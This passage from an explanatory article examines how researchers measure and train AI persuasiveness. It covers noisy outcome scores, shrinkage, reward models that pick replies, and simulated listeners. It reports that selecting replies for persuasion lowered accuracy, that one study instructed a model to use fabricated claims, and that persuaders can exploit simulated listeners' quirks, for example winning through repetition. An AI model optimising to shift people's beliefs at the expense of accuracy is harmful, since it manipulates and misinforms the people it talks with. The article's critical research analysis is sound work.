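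The first step was much more reliable than the second because it used averages over at least 660 conversations per model, with standard errors of about half a point. Dropping the six models removed only about a tenth of the conversations but raised the average effect in the collection by about half a point, nearly as much as choosing the top quarter by individual score does in the illustration.

Fine-tuning on the selected conversations increased persuasion by 0.26 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.69 (p = 0.23). This result is compatible with no gain, and also with the small gain that noisy selection would produce. With the noise in these experiments, a perfect imitation of the top quarter would gain about 0.7 points if conversations truly differ by 3 points, and an imperfect imitation would gain less. The experiment had a 78 percent chance of detecting a gain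 of 0.6 points, but only a 28 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.3. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.26 points would require more than 100,000 conversations.

Noisy selection may have contributed to the disappointing result, but one piece of evidence suggests that it wasn't the only cause. GPT-4o produced about three quarters of the conversations in the collection. In the second experiment it moved people by about 8.5 points, compared with 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two fine-tuned models, without fine-tuning. If imitation had worked well, copying even a random sample of GPT-4o's conversations should have closed much of that gap, but fine-tuning raised the small model's result to only 6.7 points. The model may have learned GPT-4o's manner without its knowledge, or without its ability to respond to what people wrote.

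The larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, went from 7.6 to 7.8 points. It had less room to improve because it was already about as persuasive as GPT-4o in the first experiment.

The models may also have learned the wrong thing from the examples. A transcript contains both sides of a conversation, and people who are easy to persuade probably write different messages from people who are not. A model that imitates the replies such people received may learn how chatbots talk to agreeable people, without becoming much more persuasive to anyone else.

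Fine-tuning did change the models' behavior. They made slightly more factual claims, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. Some possible replies were also more persuasive than others, since a separate arm that used a reward model to choose between replies increased persuasion. The cleanest test of the selection would compare a model trained on the top quarter with one trained on a random quarter of the same collection. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so its results can't distinguish poor selection from poor imitation.

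### Giving the scores to people

Debaters did not clearly benefit from similar scores either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders, who wrote to strangers about British policy issues. One group were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. After losing to the chatbots, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions.

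The coaching tool showed them their own transcripts, annotated with how far each listener's attitude had moved. They could also chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then tried again on the same issues for the same rewards. Their persuasive effect was 1.0 point larger than before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

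Each debater had only about 20 transcripts to learn from. Suppose one debater opened with a question in ten conversations and with a fact in the other ten. If the noise in each score was about 15 points, as in the earlier experiments, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. One opening could look 10 points better than the other by luck. Someone studying the annotations would find many patterns, but most of them would be false.

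Noise in the scores may not be why the coaching achieved so little, because much of the coaching did not depend on them. The debaters could copy the AI directly, and to some extent they did. Their messages became 19 percent longer, and they made 54 percent more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it can write in a short time. When they limited a chatbot to roughly human speed and message length, its effect was within about 1.7 points of the coached debaters' effect. If they are right, even perfectly accurate feedback would have left the debaters well behind the unrestricted chatbots.

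The estimate of 1.0 point also lacks a counterfactual. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so nobody knows how much the coached debaters would have improved through practice alone.

### A tournament of persuaders

Averaging over several conversations gives a better idea of who persuades well. Before their main experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 people from a representative British sample held 9,475 conversations. The people with the highest estimated ability advanced after each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the first main experiment, where 87 of them competed alongside a new group of randomly chosen laypeople.

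The tournament's winners moved people by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the new group, but they also had more money at stake and more preparation.

| | Random laypeople | Tournament winners |
|---|---|---|
| Number of persuaders | 132 | 87 |
| Hourly pay | £12 | £24 |
| Bonuses | £10 for the top tenth | About £8 per conversation, plus prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four |
| Notice | None | 4 days |
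| Practice | None | About 13 conversations over 3 hours |
| Effect compared with control group | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) | 7.2 points (5.8 to 8.7) |

The share of the 2.5-point gap that could come from picking the right people depends on how much persuaders truly differ. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within the same group differ with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But an average over 13 conversations has a standard error of about 4.2 points if the noise in each conversation has a standard deviation of 15 points. Given these figures, if the tournament were a single selection of the top tenth, the winners would be only 0.2 points better than average.

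The estimate of 0.7 is uncertain because the same noise affects it. A true spread of up to about 1.8 points would also roughly fit the number of conversations, and selection could then explain about 1.3 points of the gap. Pay, practice and preparation therefore probably account for at least half of the gap. The tournament may well have found some better persuaders, but the later comparison can't show how many.

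### Shrinking noisy estimates

The same noise makes rankings of individual persuaders misleading. The first two main experiments produced 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters once before and once after coaching. If every persuader had a true effect of 8 points and each estimate came from 13 conversations, the highest estimate would be about 20 points by luck. About 25 estimates would exceed the chatbots' average effect in these experiments, which was 13.9 points.

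Statisticians deal with this by pulling each estimate towards the mean of its group, which they call shrinkage:

shrunken estimate = group mean + w × (persuader's own average − group mean)

The weight w is the share of the variation between persuaders' averages that reflects real differences:

w = variance between persuaders / (variance between persuaders + noise variance / number of conversations)

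The coached debaters had an average effect of 9.7 points and held about 25 conversations each. With a spread of 0.7 points between persuaders and noise of 15 points per conversation, w is 0.49 / (0.49 + 225/25), or about 5 percent. A debater who averaged 15.7 points, 6 above the group's average, would get a shrunken estimate of 10.0. If she kept the same average over 1,000 conversations, w would be 69 percent and her estimate would be 13.8.

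Shrinkage builds regression to the mean into the estimate. It reduces error overall, but it can underrate an exceptional persuader, whose estimate will stay close to the group's average until she has held many conversations. The choice of group also matters, since the same debater would get a lower estimate if the researchers pulled her average towards that of the random laypeople.

The highest of the 318 shrunken estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the chatbots' 13.9. On its own, this is weak evidence that no person beats the chatbots, because shrinkage this strong would hide almost any outstanding individual. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without shrinkage, and found that three of the 318 persuaders were significantly better than the chatbots by the usual 5 percent standard. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the chatbots, chance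 alone would have produced about 16 such results. So there is no sign of a human who beats the chatbots, although with so few conversations per person, the data could not rule out a rare one.

The formula for w also applies to conversations. With true differences of 3 points and noise of 18, a single score has a weight of 2.7 percent. Ana ended 4 points above her prediction, so the best guess is that her conversation was 0.1 points better than average. The next table shows how the weight would grow if the learner could average scores over many conversations that took the same approach, assuming approaches also differ by 3 points.

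| Conversations averaged | Weight | True advantage of the top quarter of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6 points |
| 36 | 50% | 2.7 points |
| 324 | 90% | 3.6 points |

The eight rhetorical strategies differed by only about 1.2 points, so a strategy's average would need about 225 conversations, not 36, to reach a weight of 50 percent. A system can easily collect that many, because it can use a strategy thousands of times. But Ana's exact conversation will never happen again, so its score can never have more than the weight in the first row.

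## How can credit be placed on a single reply?

We can learn even less from a final rating about one reply than about the whole conversation. If seven replies contributed equally and independently to a conversation's quality, each would account for about half a percent of the variation in scores among people with the same starting attitude. Ana might have reached her 55 after six dull replies and one excellent one, or after three that helped and four that annoyed her.

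The missing outcomes also multiply. In the second experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some systems wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent one of them. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, which allows

12⁷ = 35,831,808

or about 36 million possible sequences of replies. Ana has a potential outcome for each sequence, and her final rating reveals one of them. With 20 candidates per turn, as in the third experiment, there are 1.28 billion sequences. In reality the candidates are not even fixed, because Ana's answers depend on what she reads and the chatbot writes new candidates in response.

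Comparing two candidates for the fourth reply is hardly simpler, because 1,728 sequences could lead up to that reply and 1,728 could follow each candidate. Ana's final attitude after a particular fourth reply therefore has no single value until we specify the rest of the conversation.

### What one reply adds

The usual solution is to hold the past fixed and average over the future. Let h be the conversation so far, together with anything else the chatbot knows about the person. Let Y(a) be the final attitude if the chatbot now sends reply a and then continues as it normally would. The effect of the reply is

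E[Y(a) | h] − E[Y | h]

where the second term is the expected final attitude if the chatbot picks this reply in its normal way too. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this difference the advantage of the reply.

The next table applies the definition to an invented three-reply version of Ana's conversation. It starts from 51, the average final rating of people who began at 40.

| Event | Expected final rating afterwards | Change |
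|---|---|---|
| Conversation begins | 51 | |
| Chatbot sends reply 1 | 52 | +1 |
| Ana answers | 50 | −2 |
| Chatbot sends reply 2 | 53 | +3 |
| Ana answers | 56 | +3 |
| Chatbot sends reply 3 | 54 | −2 |
| Ana gives her final rating | 55 | +1 |

The three replies score +1, +3 and −2. The other changes in the expected rating come from Ana, who responded a little worse than expected to the first reply and better than expected to the second. An algorithm that gave every reply the conversation's overall score of +4 would reinforce the third reply, even though that reply lowered the expected rating. Such mistakes average out over many conversations, but scoring each reply separately removes much of the noise.

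Each credit compares a reply with the chatbot's normal replies, so their sum, +2, is not the chatbot's effect on Ana. A chatbot whose normal replies put people off could still get positive credits. Each credit is also a conditional average effect rather than an individual one, because the expected ratings are averages over people who would have written exactly what Ana wrote. Her messages serve as an unusually long list of traits.

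Medical researchers define effects similarly for treatments that a patient receives repeatedly. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) distinguishes an effect that depends on a person's full history, which the biostatistician James Robins called a "blip", from one averaged over many histories. Researchers estimate the averaged kind in micro-randomized trials, where they randomly choose each person's treatment hundreds or even thousands of times, as with the walking suggestions in HeartSteps. For a chatbot, the blip would be the effect of one reply at Ana's exact point in the conversation. The averaged version might be the effect of quoting a statistic instead of telling a story at the fourth turn, averaged over all conversations that reach that turn.

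Both depend on how the chatbot behaves at other times. A question about Ana's job may be worth 3 points if the chatbot uses her answer later and nothing if it doesn't. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes the averaged effect as an excursion from the existing treatment schedule, so the same treatment can have different effects under different schedules. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the sign of the effect still shows whether to use a treatment more or less often than the current policy does. A learning algorithm needs the same information for its next small step, but it has to estimate the effects again once the policy has changed.

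### Predicting the end from the middle

Nobody can rerun Ana's conversation with a different fourth reply, but other people have reached similar points and received different replies. A reward model pools their outcomes, which stand in for the ones Ana would have had with other replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes reward modeling in terms of potential outcomes.

The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. The researchers cut each conversation off after every turn and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final persuasive impact from the conversation up to that point. At seven turns per conversation, this gives roughly 390,000 training examples, but still only 56,283 final outcomes. The researchers also trained the model to predict the person's next message, whether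 they gave the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation for qualities such as enjoyment and empathy. They added these tasks to keep the model from fitting the quirks of its training data.

In the later experiments, the reward model scored all the candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted impact. The table shows how much this increased persuasion.

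| Systems | Effect without selection | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, second experiment | 7.3 points | +2.32 (p < 0.001) |
| Proprietary models, second experiment | | −0.08 (p = 0.86) |
| Proprietary models, third experiment | | +0.80 (p < 0.001) |
| Proprietary models, weighted average | 9.8 points | +0.63 (p = 0.003) |

The researchers randomly assigned which conversations used the reward model, so these gains are average effects of using it to select replies. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that proprietary models gained less because their candidate replies were more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. Another possibility is that the reward model was less accurate for systems whose replies differed from those in its training data.

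If the 2.32 points were spread evenly over seven turns, each choice of reply would have added about a third of a point. With the noise in these experiments, directly comparing two replies that differ by that much would take about 64,000 conversations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Pooling conversations makes such small effects usable because the reward model can apply what it learns from one conversation to many others.

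Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Among the open models, selecting replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model was trained to predict persuasion, so a false claim lowered a candidate reply's score only if it made the reply less persuasive.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. In a separate part of the second experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 2.5 percentage points, but did not increase persuasion (the estimate was −0.73 points, p = 0.16).

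Selection also added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation among the open models. Across the eight rhetorical strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Either the reward model selected for something besides the number of claims, or the comparison between strategies understates how much a well-chosen claim can persuade.

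The reward model was trained once, on old conversations, and then only chose between replies written by language models that stayed the same. Reinforcement learning would instead change the policy itself and test the changes in new conversations. The 2.32 points are therefore evidence that a model can learn something useful about single replies from final ratings, but they don't measure how much a policy trained on such predictions would gain.

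### When a prediction is also an effect

A reward model can predict final ratings well without identifying what causes them. Suppose a canvasser asks people to sign a petition only after seeing them nod. The transcript contains the request but not the nod. A model trained on such transcripts would learn to predict agreement from requests, even though the canvasser asked because the person already agreed. The nod is a confounder, something that influences both the reply and the outcome.

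These confounders are common in human conversations. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang et al. (2020) examined how counselors' conversational habits relate to the outcomes of their conversations. A simple comparison can link a habit to good outcomes only because of the circumstances in which counselors use it. Zhang et al. therefore developed estimates that distinguish these cases from habits that could help in assigning counselors to conversations. According to *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), a language model trained on confounded data may learn the wrong relationship between texts and readers' responses, and so write worse texts.

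A system trained to imitate the canvasser might also write a request to sign and then continue as if the listener had nodded, because requests came after nods in its training data. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this error a delusion, in which a system mistakes its own actions for evidence about the world.

Each reply a text chatbot writes depends only on its instructions, the text so far, any profile of the person, and chance. Ana's private doubts may affect her final rating, but they can affect the chatbot's next reply only through the words she types or the profile it has. Among people for whom the instructions, text and profile are identical, chance alone determines who gets which reply, as in a micro-randomized trial. If the replies one person receives also don't affect anyone else's attitude, the difference in average final rating between those who got one reply and those who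 got another is a causal effect. *Shaking the foundations* likewise concludes that without hidden confounders, a system can safely treat its past actions as ordinary evidence.

This gives chatbot transcripts a real advantage over human ones, but only if the reward model receives everything that influenced the reply. Take the earlier example in which a story raises everyone's rating by 10 points and a statistic raises it by 4. Opponents would otherwise end at 30 and supporters at 70. Suppose that the chatbot knows who is who and sends the statistic to 80 percent of supporters but only 20 percent of opponents. With equal numbers of each, the average final rating is

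after a statistic: 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 34 = 66

after a story: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48

Without the profile, a reward model would favor the statistic by 18 points, although the story is 6 points better for everyone. With the profile, it could compare supporters with supporters and get the right answer. In the 2025 study, some chatbots received the person's starting attitude and their reasons for it. When the researchers trained the reward model on those conversations, they gave it the same information, plus details such as age and party that the chatbots in the first experiment did not have. The extra details are safe to include because they describe the person before the conversation.

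Other inputs are easier to overlook. A voice system may respond to a hesitant tone that the transcript omits. In the virtual reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, the chatbot sometimes received data on heart rate and pupil size, so an analysis of the text alone would miss part of what shaped its replies. The date can also matter, because if a developer releases a new version in the same week as favorable news, the new version's typical phrases will appear to persuade people.

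A subtler error occurs when the reward model's input omits the chatbot's instructions. Suppose that half of the chatbots, chosen at random, are instructed to present facts throughout the conversation. A fact in the second turn then predicts more facts later, so the reward model will credit the second reply with the effect of the later ones, despite the random assignment. The same happens if the input omits which language model is writing, because a reply in a strong model's style usually comes before more replies from the same model.

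Even complete inputs are not enough if the chatbot has rarely tried a type of reply. A type that appears in one of every 1,000 conversations would appear in about 56 of 56,283. The average of 56 final ratings has a standard error of about 2 points, several times the gain per reply in the 2025 study. If the chatbot has never sent such a reply to people like Ana, the prediction relies entirely on how much the reply resembles other replies or how much Ana resembles other people.

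Choosing the highest of 12 predictions at every turn makes this worse, because the highest prediction tends to be an overestimate (the winner's curse) and the reward model's errors are largest for unfamiliar replies. The result of −0.08 for proprietary models in the second experiment is informative because a randomized test of the whole system can show whether these choices help on average, though it can't show which predictions were wrong.

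### Asking for beliefs during the conversation

Researchers could also ask Ana for her rating after every reply. Moore, Goodman and colleagues did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), with American participants who discussed a claim with OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end.

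In the largest group with a common topic, 84 people spent four turns discussing whether social media are making people stupid. An algorithm sorted them into two groups by how their ratings moved. One group of 44 people barely changed, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. They typically moved a long way early, then drifted partly back and settled.

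The study is valuable because it shows a pattern that a final rating alone would hide, but it is weak evidence that there are two kinds of people. The researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, and it would have split even a smooth range of responses into people who moved less and people who moved more. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split depends largely on how much people moved overall.

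It is also unclear how much of the movement GPT-5 caused. It argued for the claim if a person's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise, so regression to the mean would look like persuasion. Of the 84 people, 54 started at 65 or above, and people with higher first ratings were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot. Regression could explain that pattern, but so could the fact that people with higher ratings had further to fall. Regression alone probably couldn't produce an average shift of 44 points, though it could have made the shift larger. The later drift back may also be partly regression. A large control group that answered the same repeated questions would help separate these explanations, but the study's control group completed only nine conversations.

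People who got more emotional appeals were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot (p = 0.04). To tell whether the appeals caused this, we would have to compare people whose conversations had been the same until the appeal. The analysis adjusted for the first rating and for GPT-5's use of logic and authority, but not for what people wrote. Someone who describes her worries about her children's phones may invite an emotional reply and also be easier to persuade. Moore and colleagues describe their findings on rhetoric as correlational and exploratory.

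Asking a question may change the answer. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can affect people's behavior and encourage them to keep their answers stable. If Ana has just said 48, she may stay near 48 to appear consistent. The question might also make her think harder about the last argument, or remind her that someone is watching for a change. These effects could work in opposite directions, and their size here is unknown.

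An experiment could partly measure how repeated questions affect people's opinions by asking a random half of participants for their opinion after every reply and the other half only before and after the conversation. If the final averages differed, the extra questions would have changed the outcome. Even if the averages matched, the questions might have made some people more stubborn and others more agreeable. A thumbs up, which the 2025 study collected, interrupts less than a full rating, but it measures whether a person liked a message rather than whether it changed their mind.

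Even if asking had no effect, a change between turns would not be an individual effect. Suppose Ana says 44 after the second reply and 50 after the third. The third reply may have raised her rating by 6 points. Or the second may have taken a minute to sink in, or she may have answered carelessly when she said 44. All the changes in her ratings add up to the 15 points between her first answer and her last, of which only 5 were the chatbot's effect. Asking more often splits those 15 points into smaller changes, but it doesn't remove the part that would have happened anyway.

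The pieces are also noisy. With the reliability of 0.8 assumed earlier and independent errors, the difference between two successive ratings would have a standard deviation of about 16 points even if Ana's attitude did not change. The actual noise is probably smaller because people remember their last answer, but that memory may also cause the ratings to miss real changes.

Ratings during the conversation can still help a learning algorithm. The rating just before a reply is a good baseline for the final rating, because the reply can't affect that earlier rating. But if the algorithm credits each reply only with the change in the next rating, it learns to produce quick changes, whether or not they last. In a conversation like those of the 40 people who moved most, it would give the first reply full credit for the early jump and penalize later replies for the drift back, even if they had slowed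 it.

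## Can simulated people supply the missing comparison?

If a language model plays Ana, a researcher can return to the middle of her conversation as often as they like, which is impossible with the real Ana. The model has no memory outside the text it receives, so a researcher who saves that text can restore the simulated Ana exactly, send a different reply and compare the results. This meets both of Holland's conditions for learning about one unit from repeated tests: the model does not change between tests, and an earlier test has no influence once the researcher deletes its text.

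Suppose a researcher gives a language model Ana's age, politics and first answer of 40, and has it respond as she would. The researcher runs it 100 times with the chatbot's arguments and 100 times without them. The ratings average 58 with the arguments and 46 without, so the individual effect on the simulated Ana is about 12 points. Ratings vary from run to run because language models choose their words partly at random. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the effect is about 0.8 points. More runs would reduce that error, but only by measuring the effect on the simulated Ana more precisely. They would not bring the estimate closer to the effect on the real Ana, which was 5 points.

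Asking a person for a rating may change their next one, and simulation also solves this problem. The researcher can copy the conversation, ask for the rating in the copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original conversation then continues without the question in it.

### From discarded copies to rewards

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method, PROBE-RPO, around such copies. A small language model tries to persuade a larger one to do something, such as replace a hospital protocol. The larger model plays a person whose hidden profile covers why they resist, what motivates them and how far they trust the persuader. It can accept the proposal, accept it on a condition, reject it or end the conversation undecided. Training changes only the persuader.

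After each exchange, the method copies the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question. The copy does not need to write out an answer, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. The method subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", which gives a number between −1 and +1. It does this for three questions: whether the persuader has understood the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee has become more open to the proposal. The average of the three is the belief reading, B. The reward for turn t is half the change in that reading:

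(B after turn t − B before turn t) / 2

Liu and colleagues reward the change in the persuadee's openness because rewarding its level would credit the persuader with openness that was there from the start. With a real person, a change score would also include drift and careless answers. The simulated persuadee does not drift, and the same text gives the same reading. Without a conversation the reading would not change, so the total change is the conversation's effect on that individual compared with silence. Measuring the effect compared with a neutral chat would take a separate run.

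The method credits each reply with the change in its own turn and in all later turns. These changes add up to half the difference between the final reading and the reading just before the reply, so a reply gets little credit for a jump that soon fades.

For each scenario, the method runs four conversations with the same simulated person from the same starting point and compares them. In the invented example below, all four have the same number of turns. The credits shown are for the first reply and cover the whole conversation.

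| Conversation | Final reading | Credit if B starts at −0.8 | Credit if B starts at −0.4 | Credit minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A higher starting point lowers every credit by the same amount, so subtracting the group's average removes it. This works within a single group of four, whereas with real people the missing Y(0) cancels only on average over many conversations.

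Under the paper's formula, the cancellation is exact only when the conversations are equally long. The method subtracts an average for each turn, so it subtracts more from longer conversations.

PROBE-RPO uses its copies only to ask questions, not to try out other replies. The four conversations diverge after the first message, so the method doesn't compare two fourth replies to the same history. A simulator would allow that comparison too, but would require more computing.

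### What the acceptance rate measures

Liu and colleagues tested the trained persuader on 120 new scenarios with simulated listeners. It won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of them, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained only on rewards given at the end of the conversation. Those rewards combined the listener's decision with another language model's score for strategy. A version trained on the decision alone reached 24.2 percent, and one trained on the belief readings alone reached 19.2 percent.

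Most of the gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. The share of conversations ending that way fell from 39.2 percent with the best outcome-only version to 17.5 percent with PROBE-RPO, while rejections rose from about 4 to 9 percent. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each version was trained only once. The outcome-only version's acceptance rate was 21.7 percent at one stage of its training and 35.8 percent at another.

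The belief readings measure something closer to felt persuasion than to an attitude. Two of the three questions are about the persuader, and the third asks directly about change. That format misled pollsters when they used it with people. The readings start near −1, perhaps only because the persuader has not yet said anything understanding or persuasive. A friendly chat about an unrelated topic might raise them.

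The training results confirm that the readings can rise without agreement. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the readings, the final readings were as high as before, averaging +0.67, but full acceptance was only 30.0 percent. Tying the reward to the persuadee's decision and keeping the weight on the readings moderate therefore both mattered.

The persuadee decides by rules that the researchers wrote. For example, it must end a conversation in which the persuader keeps repeating the same points. The researchers also advised every persuader in the comparison to ask about concerns first and to change its argument when one fails. Liu and colleagues tested no humans, and they acknowledge that success partly measures how well a system follows this advice.

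They did test the persuader with other listeners. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance 52 percent of the time from the model it had trained with, 75 percent from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better with each listener than the untrained models they compared it with, so it had not merely learned one model's quirks. But its success rate varied by 30 percentage points among these language models, which makes it hard to guess the rate for people.

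### A different listener, a different winner

In an earlier experiment, changing the listener had a larger effect than training the persuader. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The listener gave its position on a 7-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the reward was based on how far that position moved. The table shows the average movement over three rounds of conversation for one of the two learning algorithms tested, which gave similar results.

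| Listener | Small model before training | Small model after training | DeepSeek-R1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training helped with all three listeners. Yet even before training, the small model moved Mistral-7B further than DeepSeek-R1, a vastly larger model, moved Llama-3.1-8B.

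Cheng and You had 45 participants read 149 transcripts and assess the simulated listener's reactions. The participants found that these mostly moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves. A reaction that looks plausible to a reader can still differ from a real listener's.

Moore and colleagues, whose turn-by-turn ratings came from real people, found that simulators disagree about how persuaders rank as well as about the size of an effect, so the choice of simulator can change which persuader an engineer picks as the best. They built three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model, the second was a language model with a description of how the claim under debate relates to other beliefs, and the third used a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and updates it by fixed rules after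 every message.

Each listener then faced five leading language models and a naive persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The naive persuader ranked second when the listener was the ordinary language model, first when it was the model that had the description, and last when it was the Bayesian network. In one conversation, repetition moved the ordinary model by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 1 point. Training a persuader against the ordinary model could therefore produce a system that just repeats itself.

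The Bayesian network gives the more believable ranking, but that ranking can still be wrong, so Moore and colleagues also compared simulated conversations with those of 76 real people, matched by starting beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the other two simulators. Predicting from other people with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal because the differences are small and all the data concern one claim.

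The simulators predicted people slightly better than other people did, but predicting the group's average every time would probably have worked better than any simulator, with an error of about 0.11. This is because two randomly chosen people usually differ more from each other than from their group's average, by a factor of about 1.4 if their answers follow a bell curve.

The choice of task also changes how models rank. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 language models, with the same simulated listener wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

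Some of the disagreement reflects the models' willingness to do a task rather than their ability. Models that refused a task scored zero on it, and refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Even so, success in one simulated setting is poor evidence of success in another, so it is hard to rely on any one setting to predict results with people.

### Listeners that follow equations

Researchers can make simulated listeners less arbitrary by specifying how they should change their minds. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took equations for this from psychology and economics. One of them extends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

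new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a defendant is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. A witness then gives evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. With α and β both equal to 1, the formula is Bayes' rule and the new probability is 50 percent. If β is 0.5, the juror underreacts to the evidence and ends at 33 percent. If α is 0.5 instead, the juror gives too little weight to the earlier odds and ends at 67 percent.

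When their instructions described such rules, large language models could roughly follow them, but small ones could not reliably. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for beliefs close to the equation's answer. This reduced the average error by 26.5 percent on settings outside the training range. In one model, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures measure agreement with equations, so they would show better simulation of people only if people followed the same equations.

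Cheng and colleagues also estimated α and β for each of 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from the real verdicts. The stronger language models matched those verdicts better when their instructions included these values than when they described a judge's persona, by roughly 4.7 to 9.1 percent. This is some evidence that the equations capture something about human judgment. But each trial produced one verdict on the evidence the court heard, and nobody knows what the same court would have decided without a particular witness.

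Training with varied listeners also seems to produce better persuaders. Persuaders trained with a mixture of listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only with listeners that followed Bayes' rule, even when the final listener was GPT-5-mini. Variety makes it harder for a persuader to rely on one listener's weakness. But real people may still react in ways that none of the equations describe, and this study also didn't test the persuaders on humans.

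### Predicting averages and predicting individuals

Language models have been best at predicting average effects. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews research in which GPT-4, now several generations old, predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model was probably not just repeating results from its training data. Other research in the review found that language models could predict the results of economic field experiments but were less accurate on sensitive subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

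To choose the better of two messages, we only need to know which has the larger effect. Estimating how many points a message adds is harder, because a simulator can produce realistic answers and still get the effect wrong. Suppose real ratings average 45 in the control group and 55 after a conversation, while a simulator gives 49 and 51. Each simulated average is only 4 points off, but the simulated effect is 2 points instead of 10. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point.

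Training on data from real experiments can make simulated people's answers more realistic. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not used in training, the best model's predictions were 26 percent closer to the distribution of human answers than the same model's predictions without this training. A model can match that distribution by predicting what share of people gave each answer, without being able to predict which person gave which answer.

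Predicting whether a particular argument changed a particular person's mind is much harder. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this with ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one marked and one unmarked reply to the same post. Eight language models took the role of the original poster and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

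The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so polling several of them would probably not help much. Replies that brought in new content were more likely to persuade the real posters but less likely to persuade the models. A chatbot trained against these models might therefore learn to stay close to what a person has already said, even though new content would work better on real people.

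The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because even a perfect simulation of the posters' attitudes would not match every mark. A mark is the poster's own account of what changed their mind, and someone convinced by one reply may not bother to mark another.

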